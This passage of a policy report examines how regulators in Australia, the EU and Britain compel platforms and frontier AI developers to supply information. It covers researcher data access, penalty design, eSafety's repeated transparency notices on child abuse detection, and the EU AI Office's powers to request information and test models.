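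X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so researchers may have to wait until early 2027 for rights that took effect in August 2023. The audit will also need to examine the data as well as the application process. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X switched auditors after receiving a critical report on its handling of systemic risks. They also warn that X can lift a contractual ban on scraping and still block it technically.

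### Researchers in the German courts

A researcher who is refused data by a platform can go to court without waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that studies elections, sued X for public data ahead of Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025. A Berlin court granted an urgent order that month, but X did not provide the data before the vote. The court later rejected the claim for lack of urgency.

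The organisation tried again before Hungary's April 2026 election. In February, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide public data about the campaign. The ruling suggests that researchers can enforce Article 40(12) in their own country, which matters to small groups that could not afford to sue in Ireland.

Going to court is still a poor way to get data for studying an election, because posts disappear during the campaign and a warning about manipulation is much less useful after people have voted. Researchers would do better to apply for data months in advance, so that they have time to sue if a platform refuses. Platforms could also help by approving projects in principle before anyone knows which posts will matter.

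### What the data leave out

In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had breached Article 40(12) too. It thought their burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Researchers who get access may not notice such gaps, because they can't tell a missing post from one that never existed.

Bekavac and Palmieri measured how much content was missing from Instagram's and TikTok's official research tools. They ran test accounts on both platforms during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded everything the platforms sent to them, and then looked for the same posts through the tools. On Instagram, 49.35% of the posts were unavailable because the tool excluded accounts with too few followers. Temporary posts and live streams could disappear before the tools had collected them. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3%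 of the posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate for political posts was about twice as high. Someone using the official data to study rule-breaking would therefore miss many of the relevant videos.

The tools also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok sent 186 fields to a web browser but gave researchers 32, and for a single Instagram post the figures were 236 and 100. These counts probably overstate the loss, since many fields may matter only to a web developer. But the missing ones included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. Without them, a researcher can see that few people saw a post but not whether the platform had limited its audience. Bekavac and Palmieri also found that collecting the comments on a handful of popular posts could use up Meta's limit of 1,000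 queries a week.

Facebook had earlier given academics a dataset with a much larger error. The dataset, released through a project called Social Science One, covered how people viewed and shared links. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it left out about half of US users, those whose political leanings the company could not infer from their activity. Researchers using the US data had unknowingly been studying only the more politically engaged half.

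Suppose that 6% of the politically engaged users shared a false story in a given month, but only 1% of the others did. If the two groups were the same size, the true rate for all users would be 3.5%, but the dataset would show 6% because it included only the politically engaged. A larger sample would not fix this, because the people left out differed from those included.

Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, had found the error by comparing the dataset with Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed posts. He needed a second source to find the mistake, just as Bekavac and Palmieri needed their test accounts. Researchers could protect themselves by asking for the number of users in each group and checking it against other figures before they start. A platform should also have to tell everyone who has used a dataset as soon as it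 finds an error in it, so that researchers can correct their published results.

### Privacy, security and scraping

Platforms have good reason to be careful about giving researchers data. In the 2010s Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. X told the European Commission that someone might pose as a researcher to gather information for a business or a hostile government. It added that a large collection of public posts can reveal sensitive facts that no single post does.

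The DSA's conditions on funding and data security address much of this risk. Applicants must also request no more data than they need, and European data protection law still applies. These checks would have made Kogan's project harder to approve, since his company had a contract with an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica. They cannot stop every applicant who lies, however. For internal data, a coordinator can require researchers to analyse the data in a secure system without taking copies away. This should also reduce the risk of exposing trade secrets or how a detection system works.

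X's commercial service weakens its argument. As Bekavac and Palmieri note, X offered equivalent data to anyone who paid US$5,000 a month, so it is hard to see why the same posts were too confidential for researchers. Sharing data with researchers can still harm the people in it, even if the platform already sells that data, but a platform that cites privacy to refuse researchers should at least apply the same rules to its customers.

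Companies can also use privacy as an excuse. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising with the help of volunteers. The company cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which replied that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for research in the public interest.

Scraping raises a different problem, because a platform cannot easily tell a university's software from that of a company such as Clearview, which built a facial recognition service from scraped photographs. X also complained about the burden on its systems and the loss of paying customers. The Commission replied that X could exempt eligible researchers from its scraping ban while still detecting and blocking everyone else. It rejected X's suggestion that researchers should first ask permission, because the wait would itself be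 an undue delay. X said that nobody had asked to scrape its public data, but it had not advertised any way to make such a request.

Under the Commission's answer, X still needs a way to recognise eligible researchers. If researchers identify their accounts in advance, X could treat those accounts differently, as it could with a regulator's test accounts. A coordinator could instead keep a confidential register of researchers' accounts and confirm that an account was on it only if X tried to block that account.

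Privacy and research are hardest to reconcile when posts have been deleted. A teenager who removes an embarrassing photograph has a much stronger claim to keep it out of a research archive than a political advertiser whose propaganda the platform took down. Researchers also need the removed propaganda to judge whether the platform acted quickly enough. The rules could let approved researchers examine posts that the platform removed, in a secure system and for a limited time, but exclude posts that users deleted themselves. Australia could consider this distinction when it writes the rules for its planned research scheme.

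## Setting penalties that secure an answer

X Corp challenged both eSafety's A$610,500 infringement notice and the European Commission's €120 million fine in court, so the size of a penalty does not by itself decide whether a company accepts it. A company deciding whether to answer a regulator's questions will also consider how likely it is to have to pay a penalty, how long it can delay payment, and how much its answers would harm it.

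### When silence is cheaper

A company that cares only about money gains by not answering if

*p × d × F + L < C*

- *F* is what it must pay if it loses, including any of the regulator's legal costs.
- *p* is the chance that it really pays, which means that the regulator acts, wins and collects the money.
- *d* is a discount for delay. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a dollar due in three years costs it about 75 cents today.
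- *L* is the other costs of refusing, such as its own lawyers and bad publicity.
- *C* is the cost of answering, including staff time and any damage that the truth would do.

Suppose a company in X's position had decided in March 2023 to say nothing, and its case had then gone as X's did. *F* would be A$750,000, the A$650,000 penalty plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. Payment fell due more than three years after the deadline, so *d* would be about 0.74, reducing the sum to A$555,000. If the company thought the merger argument had a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the expected penalty would fall to A$370,000. The company would gain by staying silent if answering cost more than A$370,000 plus its legal bills and the bad publicity.

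Answering could easily cost a platform as much as the penalty. According to Information Age, the questions that X answered badly or not at all included how quickly it responded to reports of abuse and how it detected livestreamed abuse. An unflattering answer to either could lose a platform a large advertiser. Information Age, citing Bloomberg, put X's net revenue for 2024 at about A$3.63 billion. The penalty was roughly 0.018% of that, or an hour and a half of revenue. Justice Wheelahan of the Federal Court of Australia said that a penalty near the maximum would be "a real deterrent" for a company as large as X. But the maximum was only A$687,500 (2,500 penalty units of A$275), so he could not have gone much higher.

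X supplied the missing answers within weeks of eSafety's follow-up letter, so this sum does not explain its conduct. The company probably had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to keep operating in Australia without a prolonged dispute with the regulator.

For a company like 4chan, the chance of paying (*p*) matters most. Ofcom's first fine was £20,000 plus £100 a day, with the daily penalties stopping at £6,000, so the full fine (*F*) was £26,000. By October 2026, Ofcom had collected about 2% of the total it had fined providers under the Online Safety Act. If 4chan's chance of paying were also 2%, the expected penalty would be £520. Collecting 20% of its fines would increase deterrence as much as multiplying every fine by ten.

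A regulator can also reduce *C* by keeping commercially damaging details confidential, as the court did with X's answers, or by dropping unnecessary questions that would take weeks of engineering to answer.

### What the laws allow

The laws' maximum penalties for failing to answer differ far more than the wording of the duties. The table shows each maximum for a company with X's 2024 revenue, assuming that revenue is the turnover each law measures.

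| Law | Ceiling for not answering | For a company with X's revenue | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, at the time of X's breach | 2,500 penalty units | A$687,500 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Australia, September 2026 draft | 30,000 penalty units | A$10.9 million | 26 hours |
| EU, after a formal decision under the DSA | 1% of turnover | A$36 million | Under 4 days |
| UK, Online Safety Act | The greater of £18 million or 10% of turnover | A$363 million | About 5 weeks |

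The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for a company of X's size would be about A$500,000 a day. Two days of penalties would exceed the whole Australian penalty. New Zealand may set its maximum penalty as high as Britain's. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *What the Online Safety Bill means for digital platforms operating in New Zealand* (2026) describes a bill on age limits and child safety risk assessments with a maximum penalty of NZ$40 million or 10% of global turnover, whichever is greater.

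To apply a ceiling based on turnover, the regulator has to know the turnover. Ofcom asked 4chan for that figure in one of the two notices that 4chan ignored. Ofcom could still rely on the £18 million alternative, but it could not tell whether £26,000 was trivial to 4chan or a large part of its income. A law could let the regulator estimate the revenue of a company that doesn't respond, and leave the company to prove the estimate wrong.

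### The new Australian ceiling

Delia Rickard's review for the Department of Infrastructure recommended a maximum penalty of A$50 million or 5% of global annual turnover, whichever is greater. In October 2024 the maximum was A$782,500. Rickard noted that Apple and Microsoft, two of the companies it was meant to deter, were each worth more than US$3 trillion, while Australia's annual output was US$1.7 trillion. One contributor to the review doubted that the companies would feel the penalty even as a "parking ticket". Rickard also pointed out that Ireland, Britain and the EU had tied penalties to turnover, and that Australia's competition and privacy laws took turnover into account.

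Rickard meant the higher penalties to cover failures to report. The review lists duties that might need enforcement, including producing transparency reports, complying with lawful requests for information, and honestly providing what the regulator needs to monitor compliance.

In the Australian Government's September 2026 draft, breaching the duty of care carried 60,000 penalty units and ignoring a transparency notice carried 6,000. Courts can impose up to five times these amounts on a company, so at A$364 a unit the maximum would be A$109 million for breaching the duty of care and A$10.9 million for ignoring a notice. Lander & Rogers likewise put transparency reporting in the lower of two penalty tiers.

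Parliament then raised the maximum penalty. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reported that amendments by the Greens increased it from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue, while Information Age gave the new maximum as A$109 million or up to 5%. Neither report specifies which breaches the 5% covers. But in the draft, A$109 million was the maximum for breaching the duty of care, which suggests that the amendments raised that penalty and left the one for ignoring a transparency notice at about A$10.9 million. That would still be 16 times the maximum that X faced. If the 5% also covers failure to report, the maximum for a company of X's size would be about A$180 million.

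### Whether larger fines produce more answers

No regulator has sent the same notice to similar companies under different penalty ceilings, so the evidence on the effect of penalty size is indirect. Legal academics disagree about fines in general. In university media releases quoted by So, Aashish Srivastava of Monash University expected the 5% ceiling to strengthen deterrence for very large platforms, while Tina Popa of RMIT University doubted that regulators' fines are always enough to change the largest companies' behaviour.

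The Australian cases can support either view. X spent two and a half years contesting a A$610,500 penalty, and Telegram took eSafety to court over A$957,780 before dropping the case. Companies that fight so hard over small sums presumably care more about something else, such as avoiding a precedent that would help regulators elsewhere. If so, a larger fine might only have led them to spend more on lawyers. But the low maximum also made fighting less risky, because X knew it could lose little more than the amount it had refused to pay.

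High maximum fines have not stopped litigation in Britain. Meta, TikTok and X all faced a possible fine of 10% of their revenue when they challenged Ofcom's demands for moderation figures in court in 2026, and all three lost. For companies with offices and income in the country, the main effect of a high maximum fine may be that they challenge a notice in court instead of ignoring it, which at least leads to a decision.

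Regulators also rarely use much of their power. For late or missing information, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, AVS Group £50,000 and Youngtek Solutions £100,000, each less than 1% of the £18 million the law allows regardless of a company's revenue. The Commission's first fine under the DSA came more than two years after the largest platforms had to start complying, and it was not for an unanswered information request. Companies will base *F* on the fines they see, so a maximum fine that a regulator never approaches probably deters them less each year.

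This evidence supports raising a maximum penalty as low as Australia's old one, under which a large platform could treat the fine for not answering as a minor expense. It gives much less reason to think that raising the maximum from 1% of turnover to 10% would produce better answers. Above a certain level, faster decisions and a better chance of collecting the fine are likely to matter more than a higher maximum.

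### Daily penalties

A single fine punishes a missed deadline but gives the company little reason to answer afterwards. Under the maximum that X and eSafety agreed on, replying 37 days late could cost as much as never replying. A daily penalty increases the total for each further day the company doesn't answer.

eSafety's infringement notice did charge X for each of the 37 days, but X received it in October 2023, five months after supplying the answers. A daily penalty cannot hurry a company that doesn't know about it. eSafety could have stated the daily amount in its letter of April 2023, when the answers were still missing.

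Whether a court counts each day of delay as a separate breach can matter more than the maximum penalty per breach. If the court had counted each of X's 37 days separately, the maximum would have been about A$25 million. Instead, the parties agreed that the maximum was A$687,500, and the judge accepted this without discussing the daily count. The September draft would let eSafety use its own infringement notices to charge a company 600 penalty units, or about A$218,000, for each alleged breach. If eSafety again counted every day as a breach, a delay like X's would cost A$8.1 million.

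Daily penalties lose their effect if they are too low or stop too soon. The daily penalties for 4chan's unanswered notices ended after 60 days, after which 4chan owed nothing more for continuing not to answer. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) gives the daily rates Ofcom attached to its later fines: £500 for having no age checks, £200 for an inadequate risk assessment and £100 for deficient terms of service. In June 2026 it appeared to RPC that 4chan had still not complied with any of them.

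An uncapped daily penalty would be unfair to a company with a serious legal objection, because it might grow for years while the courts considered the objection. The court could pause the penalty if the company filed its answers under seal. The regulator could open them only if it won. The company could still argue its case but would no longer gain from delay.

### Settlements and court orders

An agreed penalty can be worth more to a regulator than a larger fine after a trial, because payment is sooner and more certain. The discount for settling should therefore shrink as the case goes on. When X settled in 2026, it paid about 5% less than the maximum. It owed A$139,500 more than the original infringement notice had demanded, an increase of about 8% a year, which is similar to the interest on a loan. The delay therefore cost X very little beyond its own legal bills.

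The Australian government plans to start with milder measures. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* says companies will first get a chance to correct deficiencies, after which eSafety can use warnings, directions, undertakings, infringement notices and finally the courts. Rickard also wanted eSafety to try persuasion first, and to litigate without hesitation if that failed. This approach suits a company that misunderstood a question, but a company that wants to delay could use every step to gain a few more months. eSafety could prevent that by setting a single final deadline at the start.

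The draft also lets eSafety ask a court for an injunction ordering a company to comply with a transparency notice. A company that disobeys the injunction risks being in contempt of court. Because an injunction is aimed at getting the answer, it is a better remedy than a penalty case when the regulator needs information soon. However, it works only if the court can enforce it against the company.

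### Publicity and personal liability

Justice Wheelahan thought a public declaration against X would help deter other breaches. A declaration doesn't itself make the company pay anything, so its deterrent effect depends on how much the company's advertisers or users care about it. A platform that sells advertising to banks and supermarkets may fear a judge's finding that it withheld information about child abuse. 4chan has little reason to worry, because defying regulators probably doesn't hurt its standing with its users.

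A regulator can create some of the same publicity without going to court by issuing a formal warning. The September draft expressly allows eSafety to publish warnings about missed transparency reports. Each warning should name the questions that the company failed to answer, so that advertisers and journalists can ask them too. The 2023 warning to Google did not name them.

Personal liability may persuade a manager to insist that the company reply to a regulator. In Britain, a named manager can face a criminal conviction if the company ignores a notice, and even a small chance of that may be enough. A fine of A$650,000, by contrast, falls on shareholders, who may hardly notice it. Rickard's recommendations on holding individuals accountable concern users who post abuse, not executives, and the draft's penalty for ignoring a transparency notice falls on the provider.

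Regulators have good reasons to use personal liability sparingly. A company may give the liable role to a junior employee who cannot make engineers cooperate, and capable people may refuse it. Liability also has little effect on a manager who lives abroad and never visits the regulator's country. It works best when it applies to someone with real authority over the company's answers and punishes deliberate silence rather than mistakes.

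### The case against very large fines for paperwork

An unanswered question does not injure anyone by itself. TikTok and OnlyFans gave Ofcom wrong figures without any sign of deliberate deceit, and a fine of 5% of turnover for such errors would be disproportionate. It could also make the information worse, because lawyers would answer as narrowly as possible and companies would have more reason to hide mistakes they discovered. A fixed maximum of A$10.9 million creates a different problem, because it is about 0.3% of X's revenue but could exceed the entire income of a small chatbot company. Courts can set a lower penalty, but a small company may not be able to afford to go to court.

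ABC News reported that the US ambassador to Australia, David Brat, objected to the 5% ceiling, arguing that vague definitions of harm, backed by such penalties, would push platforms to censor lawful speech. This is a stronger objection to fines under the duty of care than to fines for not answering a regulator, because a company can answer a question about its moderators without removing any posts.

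But some failures to answer are too serious to treat as paperwork. A UK Government policy paper on cyber security penalties criticises an existing test for the highest fines because the test considers the impact of a breach but overlooks how badly ignoring an information notice can frustrate regulation. Without the answer, the regulator may never learn how serious the underlying problem is.

Australia's two penalty tiers could make ignoring a notice less costly than answering it. Suppose an honest report would raise a company's chance of being fined 5% of its revenue for breaching the duty of care by ten percentage points. For a company with X's revenue, that adds about A$18 million to the expected cost of answering. If the maximum penalty for ignoring the notice is A$10.9 million, the company would do better to ignore it, even if it were certain to pay the full amount. The problem is smaller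 where the regulator can prove the breach without information from the company, as Ofcom could with 4chan's missing age checks.

A better division would depend on the company's conduct. Late, incomplete and mistaken answers could stay in the lower tier, with a discount for companies that correct them. Deliberate refusal or concealment could carry the same maximum as the breach the company might be hiding, if the regulator proves intent. The law could also let courts infer from an unexplained refusal that the answer would have been damaging, which would remove much of the benefit of silence without a larger fine.

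## Publishing the answers and measuring what changes

Once a company has answered, the regulator can publish the answers in full, publish a summary or keep them confidential. Full publication lets outsiders check the regulator's interpretation, but it may expose trade secrets or help criminals. A summary avoids most of that risk, although readers have to trust the regulator's choice of what to leave out. Confidential answers can still guide an investigation, but they put no public pressure on the company.

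eSafety normally publishes summaries. A company has to answer even if the information is confidential, and it can then mark what it wants withheld and explain why. Under eSafety's guidance, the information must fall into one of four categories: trade secrets and similar commercial information, other sensitive business information, law enforcement and public safety, or personal information. The company must also show that the harm from publishing it would outweigh the public interest in transparency.

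### X's sealed answers

The public can normally inspect a statement of agreed facts in an Australian court file. In X's penalty case, Justice Wheelahan sealed the answers in two annexures to the statement so that offenders could not use them to evade detection. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment, eSafety did not oppose X's request for secrecy, so nobody in court argued for publication. The order still allows government officials to disclose the information in the course of their duties, which presumably leaves eSafety free to publish summaries.

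The judge's reason is convincing for some information, such as a list of the words a platform searches for, because offenders would learn which words to avoid. It is much less convincing for the number of moderators or the median time to answer a complaint. The order covers both annexures in full, but redacted versions could have protected the detection systems while releasing the rest.

Secrecy can also spare a company embarrassment, which is a problem because the Australian scheme relies on embarrassment. The government wrote in its explanatory memorandum for the Act that reporting would encourage improvement by "imposing reputational costs for non-compliance". A company could present a bad figure as business information whose release would harm it unreasonably, even though embarrassment is not one of eSafety's four categories. If a company cites public safety, the regulator should ask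 how an offender would use the information.

eSafety had already published a summary of X's answers in October 2023, along with the answers of Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*. X then told eSafety that its answer about detecting livestreamed child abuse had been inaccurate "due to an inadvertent error", and supplied a new one. Publication may have led someone at X to reread the answer, though eSafety does not explain how X found the mistake.

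Regulators also withhold information. Platforms told eSafety that by mid-December 2025 they had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts under Australia's minimum age law. eSafety published the total but claimed public interest immunity over each platform's figure, because disclosure could prejudice its investigations. That is a good reason for a delay, but readers cannot tell from the total which platforms did little, so eSafety should release the separate figures once the investigations end.

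### Asking the same companies every six months

eSafety's first report on child sexual exploitation, in December 2022, covered Apple, Meta, WhatsApp, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and Omegle. The October 2023 report covered the second group of companies. In July 2024 eSafety sent periodic notices to eight providers, partly because many of them had revealed safety problems in their earlier answers. They were Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp. Since Meta owns WhatsApp and Microsoft owned Skype, the eight belonged to six corporate groups.

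eSafety's *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025) summarised the first answers, which covered 15 June to 15 December 2024. It showed large differences even between services with the same owner. Human moderators at Threads took a median of 33 minutes to respond to a user's report of child abuse material, while WhatsApp estimated 27 hours. Apple could not state how much of the material it had detected itself and how much users had reported, because it had not tracked this.

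The second report came out in February 2026 and the third on 14 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse*). The table gives examples from eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* and *Periodic notice Report 3*. "Known" material is what experts have already identified, and software can find it by hash matching. Language analysis looks for phrases that offenders use, for example in sexual extortion, where they threaten to share intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more images.

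| Company | February 2026 report (January to June 2025) | July 2026 report (July to December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Turned on nudity warnings by default for under-13s; used no tools to detect new abuse material | Had extended the default to under-18s; still used no language analysis on iMessage |
| Discord | Began matching known videos, in a limited form; had stopped using language analysis | Began blocking links to known material; made no commitment to bring language analysis back |
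| Google | Joined a US programme for matching images of children; used no tools for new material on Gmail, Chat, Meet or Messages | Began matching known videos on Gmail and Chat; received no user reports of child abuse through Messages |
| Meta | Used more sources for its lists of extortion terms; did not detect live abuse in Messenger calls | Began using two new tools to detect grooming; still did not detect live abuse in Messenger calls |
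| Microsoft | Extended matching of known images to Outlook attachments sent worldwide, not only from North America | Introduced a tool to detect live abuse in Teams calls; used no language analysis on Teams |
| Skype | Ran a tool to detect abuse in high-risk video calls from February 2025 | Had closed in May 2025 |
| Snap | Cut moderators' median time to deal with a report from 90 minutes to 11 | Found that 0.30% of Australian teenagers who received a warning chose to report or block the sender |
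| WhatsApp | Did not detect live abuse in video calls | Still did not detect it; had no reporting category for child abuse |

### What one notice would have missed

Discord's answers show the value of repeating the questions. In 2024 Discord was trialling language analysis to detect the sexual extortion of children in direct messages. If eSafety had asked only once, that year, the published answers would have listed the tool as a safeguard, and readers might have assumed it was permanent. By the second round Discord had ended the trial, telling eSafety that the tool's signals were not accurate enough. In the third round it was still exploring options but gave no specific plans.

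Repeated notices also let eSafety check whether companies finish the safeguards they say they are working on. In the second round, Google was developing video matching for Gmail and Chat, Microsoft was working on blocking links to known abuse material in Outlook and Teams, and Apple planned to extend its default warnings to everyone under 18. By the third round, all three had finished this work. The reports contain no clear example of a company failing to build a safeguard it had promised, but two years may be too short to find one. Google, for instance, committed itself to very little when it said it was researching whether software could detect new abuse material across more of its services "where feasible".

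Repeating a question is less useful if a company can keep leaving it unanswered. Capital Brief's *eSafety reiterates call on tech giants to deploy more content scanning tools* reported Inman Grant's complaint that Apple and YouTube had not said how many user reports of child sexual abuse they received. By April 2026, eSafety had not taken formal action over any company's answers to a periodic notice.

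The reports are also better at recording whether a safeguard exists than whether it works. Of the Australian teenagers who received Snap's warning, 99.64% clicked through to the message. Google had added a way to report abuse within Messages, but eSafety found the form long and complicated. Nobody worldwide used it to report child abuse during the period, though it may have been available for only part of that time. A regulator could routinely ask for usage figures on every safeguard that depends on users doing something.

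### Whether publication caused the improvements

Companies improved between rounds, and eSafety credits its reports with helping, but its first periodic report, published in August 2025, could not have caused most of the changes. eSafety's February 2026 press release described them as improvements since that report, but the second round covered January to June 2025, so most of them came before it was published. The companies may have acted because they knew eSafety would ask again, or because of its reports in 2022 and 2023.

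Binding Australian standards also took effect on 22 December 2024, a week after the first reporting period ended. They require messaging and file storage services to disrupt and deter child abuse material. A company that improved in 2025 might have done so to protect its reputation, to avoid penalties under the standards, or for both reasons.

| Change | Reason to credit disclosure | Other possible explanation |
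|---|---|---|
| Apple let Australian children report unwanted nude images to it in late 2024 | eSafety had published the gap in 2022 | The change took almost two years, and the standards were about to start |
| Microsoft began matching known images stored on OneDrive | eSafety had criticised the gap in earlier reports | Microsoft already planned the change when it answered the first periodic notice |
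| Snap dealt with reports faster | It knew that eSafety would ask for the figure again | The standards had just started |
| Discord began blocking links to known abuse material | It had joined a scheme that supplies lists of links in 2023 but did not use them until after the August 2025 report | The standards applied to Discord too |
| Microsoft began detecting live abuse in Teams calls | eSafety named the gap in August 2025, and the tool appeared by December | Microsoft had already built a similar tool for Skype |

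The evidence for an effect is probably strongest for Discord and Microsoft Teams, because both changes appeared in the first round that could show a reaction to the August 2025 report. In eSafety's *Senate Estimates opening address*, Inman Grant called Apple's new reporting feature a demonstration of "the power of transparency". Transparency may have prompted the feature, but many other causes are possible over a two-year gap.

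Companies also respond to private pressure. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Inman Grant announced that Apple had removed or issued warnings to more than 100 apps that pair strangers for video chats, and had terminated the accounts of dozens of developers. She attributed this to eSafety's engagement with Apple and did not mention a transparency notice.

Sexual extortion of adults offers a rough way to separate the effect of publicity from that of the binding standards, because eSafety asks about it but the standards don't cover it. Google joined a scheme for matching adults' intimate images, and Meta started expanding a grooming tool to cover extortion. But Apple, Google and Microsoft did not use language analysis to detect adult extortion on the main messaging services that eSafety had criticised. This suggests that publicity alone is a weak incentive. However, those services also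 lacked the same tools for children, so the standards had not closed those gaps either.

Academic research on mandatory platform transparency has mostly tested whether the data are accurate and comparable, as in the studies of the EU's moderation database. Some research has examined conduct under Germany's NetzDG, and the economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts became less hateful after the law took effect. But networks also faced fines under NetzDG for failing to remove illegal posts, so the change can't be attributed to the reports alone.

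A regulator could design its notices to provide better evidence of their effects. If eSafety had randomly chosen four of the eight companies to start reporting a year before the others, it could have later asked the second group about that same year and compared the two groups. Eight companies are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison would have helped separate the effect of reporting from the effect of changes in the law that applied to all the companies at once.

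### Gaps that lasted through several reports

Many of the gaps in the July 2026 report were old. In August 2025, eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* noted that the regulator had already reported the lack of live abuse detection on FaceTime, Discord, Teams and Skype. By the end of 2025, only Microsoft used such tools in video calls. Over several rounds of reporting, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Snap had also failed to use tools to detect new abuse material on some or all of their services.

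Most of the improvements extended an established tool to another product. Matching known images is cheap and very accurate, so a company has little excuse for not doing it. Detecting new material or a crime in progress is harder, especially with end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages. Google Messages, Facebook Messenger and Discord's calls gained such encryption between 2022 and 2024, which protected users' privacy but reduced what the companies could detect.

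eSafety's own statements about the difficulty are not entirely consistent. eSafety said in July 2026 that technology already exists to detect live abuse better, but its report also called on companies to work together to develop such technology. Encryption does not explain every gap, though. Microsoft Teams is not end-to-end encrypted by default, and Microsoft still used no proactive tools there to detect sexual extortion.

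It is even harder to tell whether people became safer. eSafety received 2,206 complaints of sexual extortion in the second half of 2025. Instagram appeared in 695 of them, WhatsApp in 612 and Telegram, which was not part of the periodic series, in 558. Instagram used language analysis more widely than several of the other services, so a list of tools is a poor guide to where people are harmed. Complaint numbers are also unreliable, because they depend on how many people use a service and how many know about eSafety.

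### Naming gaps or fixing them

One criticism of this approach is that a regulator can keep naming the same gaps instead of getting companies to fix them. Each report takes months of work and produces a day or two of bad publicity, and then a company can wait for the next one. Inman Grant herself called compelled transparency "a very labour-intensive process" in iTnews' *Transparency is uncomfortable for big tech companies*. The staff who compare hundreds of answers could otherwise investigate breaches of binding rules.

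eSafety prepared for this criticism before parliamentary hearings in May 2026. Its briefing notes included the question of why it had not taken enforcement action against companies that fell short of the Expectations. The suggested answer was that the Expectations "are about transparency rather than enforcement", and that eSafety considers using the binding codes and standards when gaps persist. It can use a company's answers to assess compliance with those rules, which carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million. But the standards require detection technology only where it is appropriate, so a gap that eSafety criticises may still be lawful.

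Other people can also use the published answers. For example, International Justice Mission Australia's *Live Online Child Abuse Still Accessible on Popular Video Calling Platforms* (2026) used the February report to publicise how little progress companies had made on video calls.

A better defence of the reports is that they helped eSafety argue for stronger rules. Industry groups submitted draft safety codes in November 2022, and a month later eSafety published the first companies' answers. iTnews' *Platforms “doing shockingly little” to detect abuse material says eSafety Commissioner* reported that eSafety then told senators it strongly expected the codes to commit companies to proactive detection. In 2023 eSafety refused to register the drafts for messaging and file storage and wrote the binding standards itself. It could cite companies' admissions that large services such as iCloud and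 OneDrive were not scanning stored files for known abuse images. eSafety had its own reasons to want such rules, but without those answers the companies could more easily have argued that the rules were unnecessary.

The connection between eSafety's reports and legislation is weaker for Australia's minimum age law. eSafety collected information from seven providers in late 2024 and published it in February 2025, after Parliament had passed the law, so the report could only help implement it. The reports may have contributed more to the new duty of care, because they documented companies that answered eSafety's questions but left the same gaps open for years.

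## What governments can already demand from frontier AI developers

eSafety could track the same gaps from one report to the next because Australian law let it put the same questions to the same companies. The EU has had a comparable power over frontier AI developers since August 2026. California and New York mostly require developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, so officials there who want to ask their own questions have to rely on general investigative powers or go to court.

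### The EU's powers to ask, test and fine

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It places its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological and chemical incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the risks these providers must address. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

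*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act makes providers keep, "or any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. Officials can therefore write their own questions, although they must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

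Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is the same for breaching the Act's safety duties. A developer therefore cannot reduce its maximum fine by withholding information about a safety breach, as a platform could under Australia's September 2026 draft.

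The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can also test a model itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can do so if the answers to a request were insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets officials demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the same access as the company's own employees. Ofcom's power to watch a test is much weaker, because the platform's staff run the test.

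Commission officials can require the developer to turn off any logs that would record their tests, so that the company cannot read the prompts and adjust the model to do well on them. The Commission would then need to keep its own thorough records, because the developer would have no logs of the tests with which to confirm or dispute a surprising result.

Staffing may be the bigger constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Applying that test strictly would rule out many of the people who know these models best.

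### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, outlined the subjects in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

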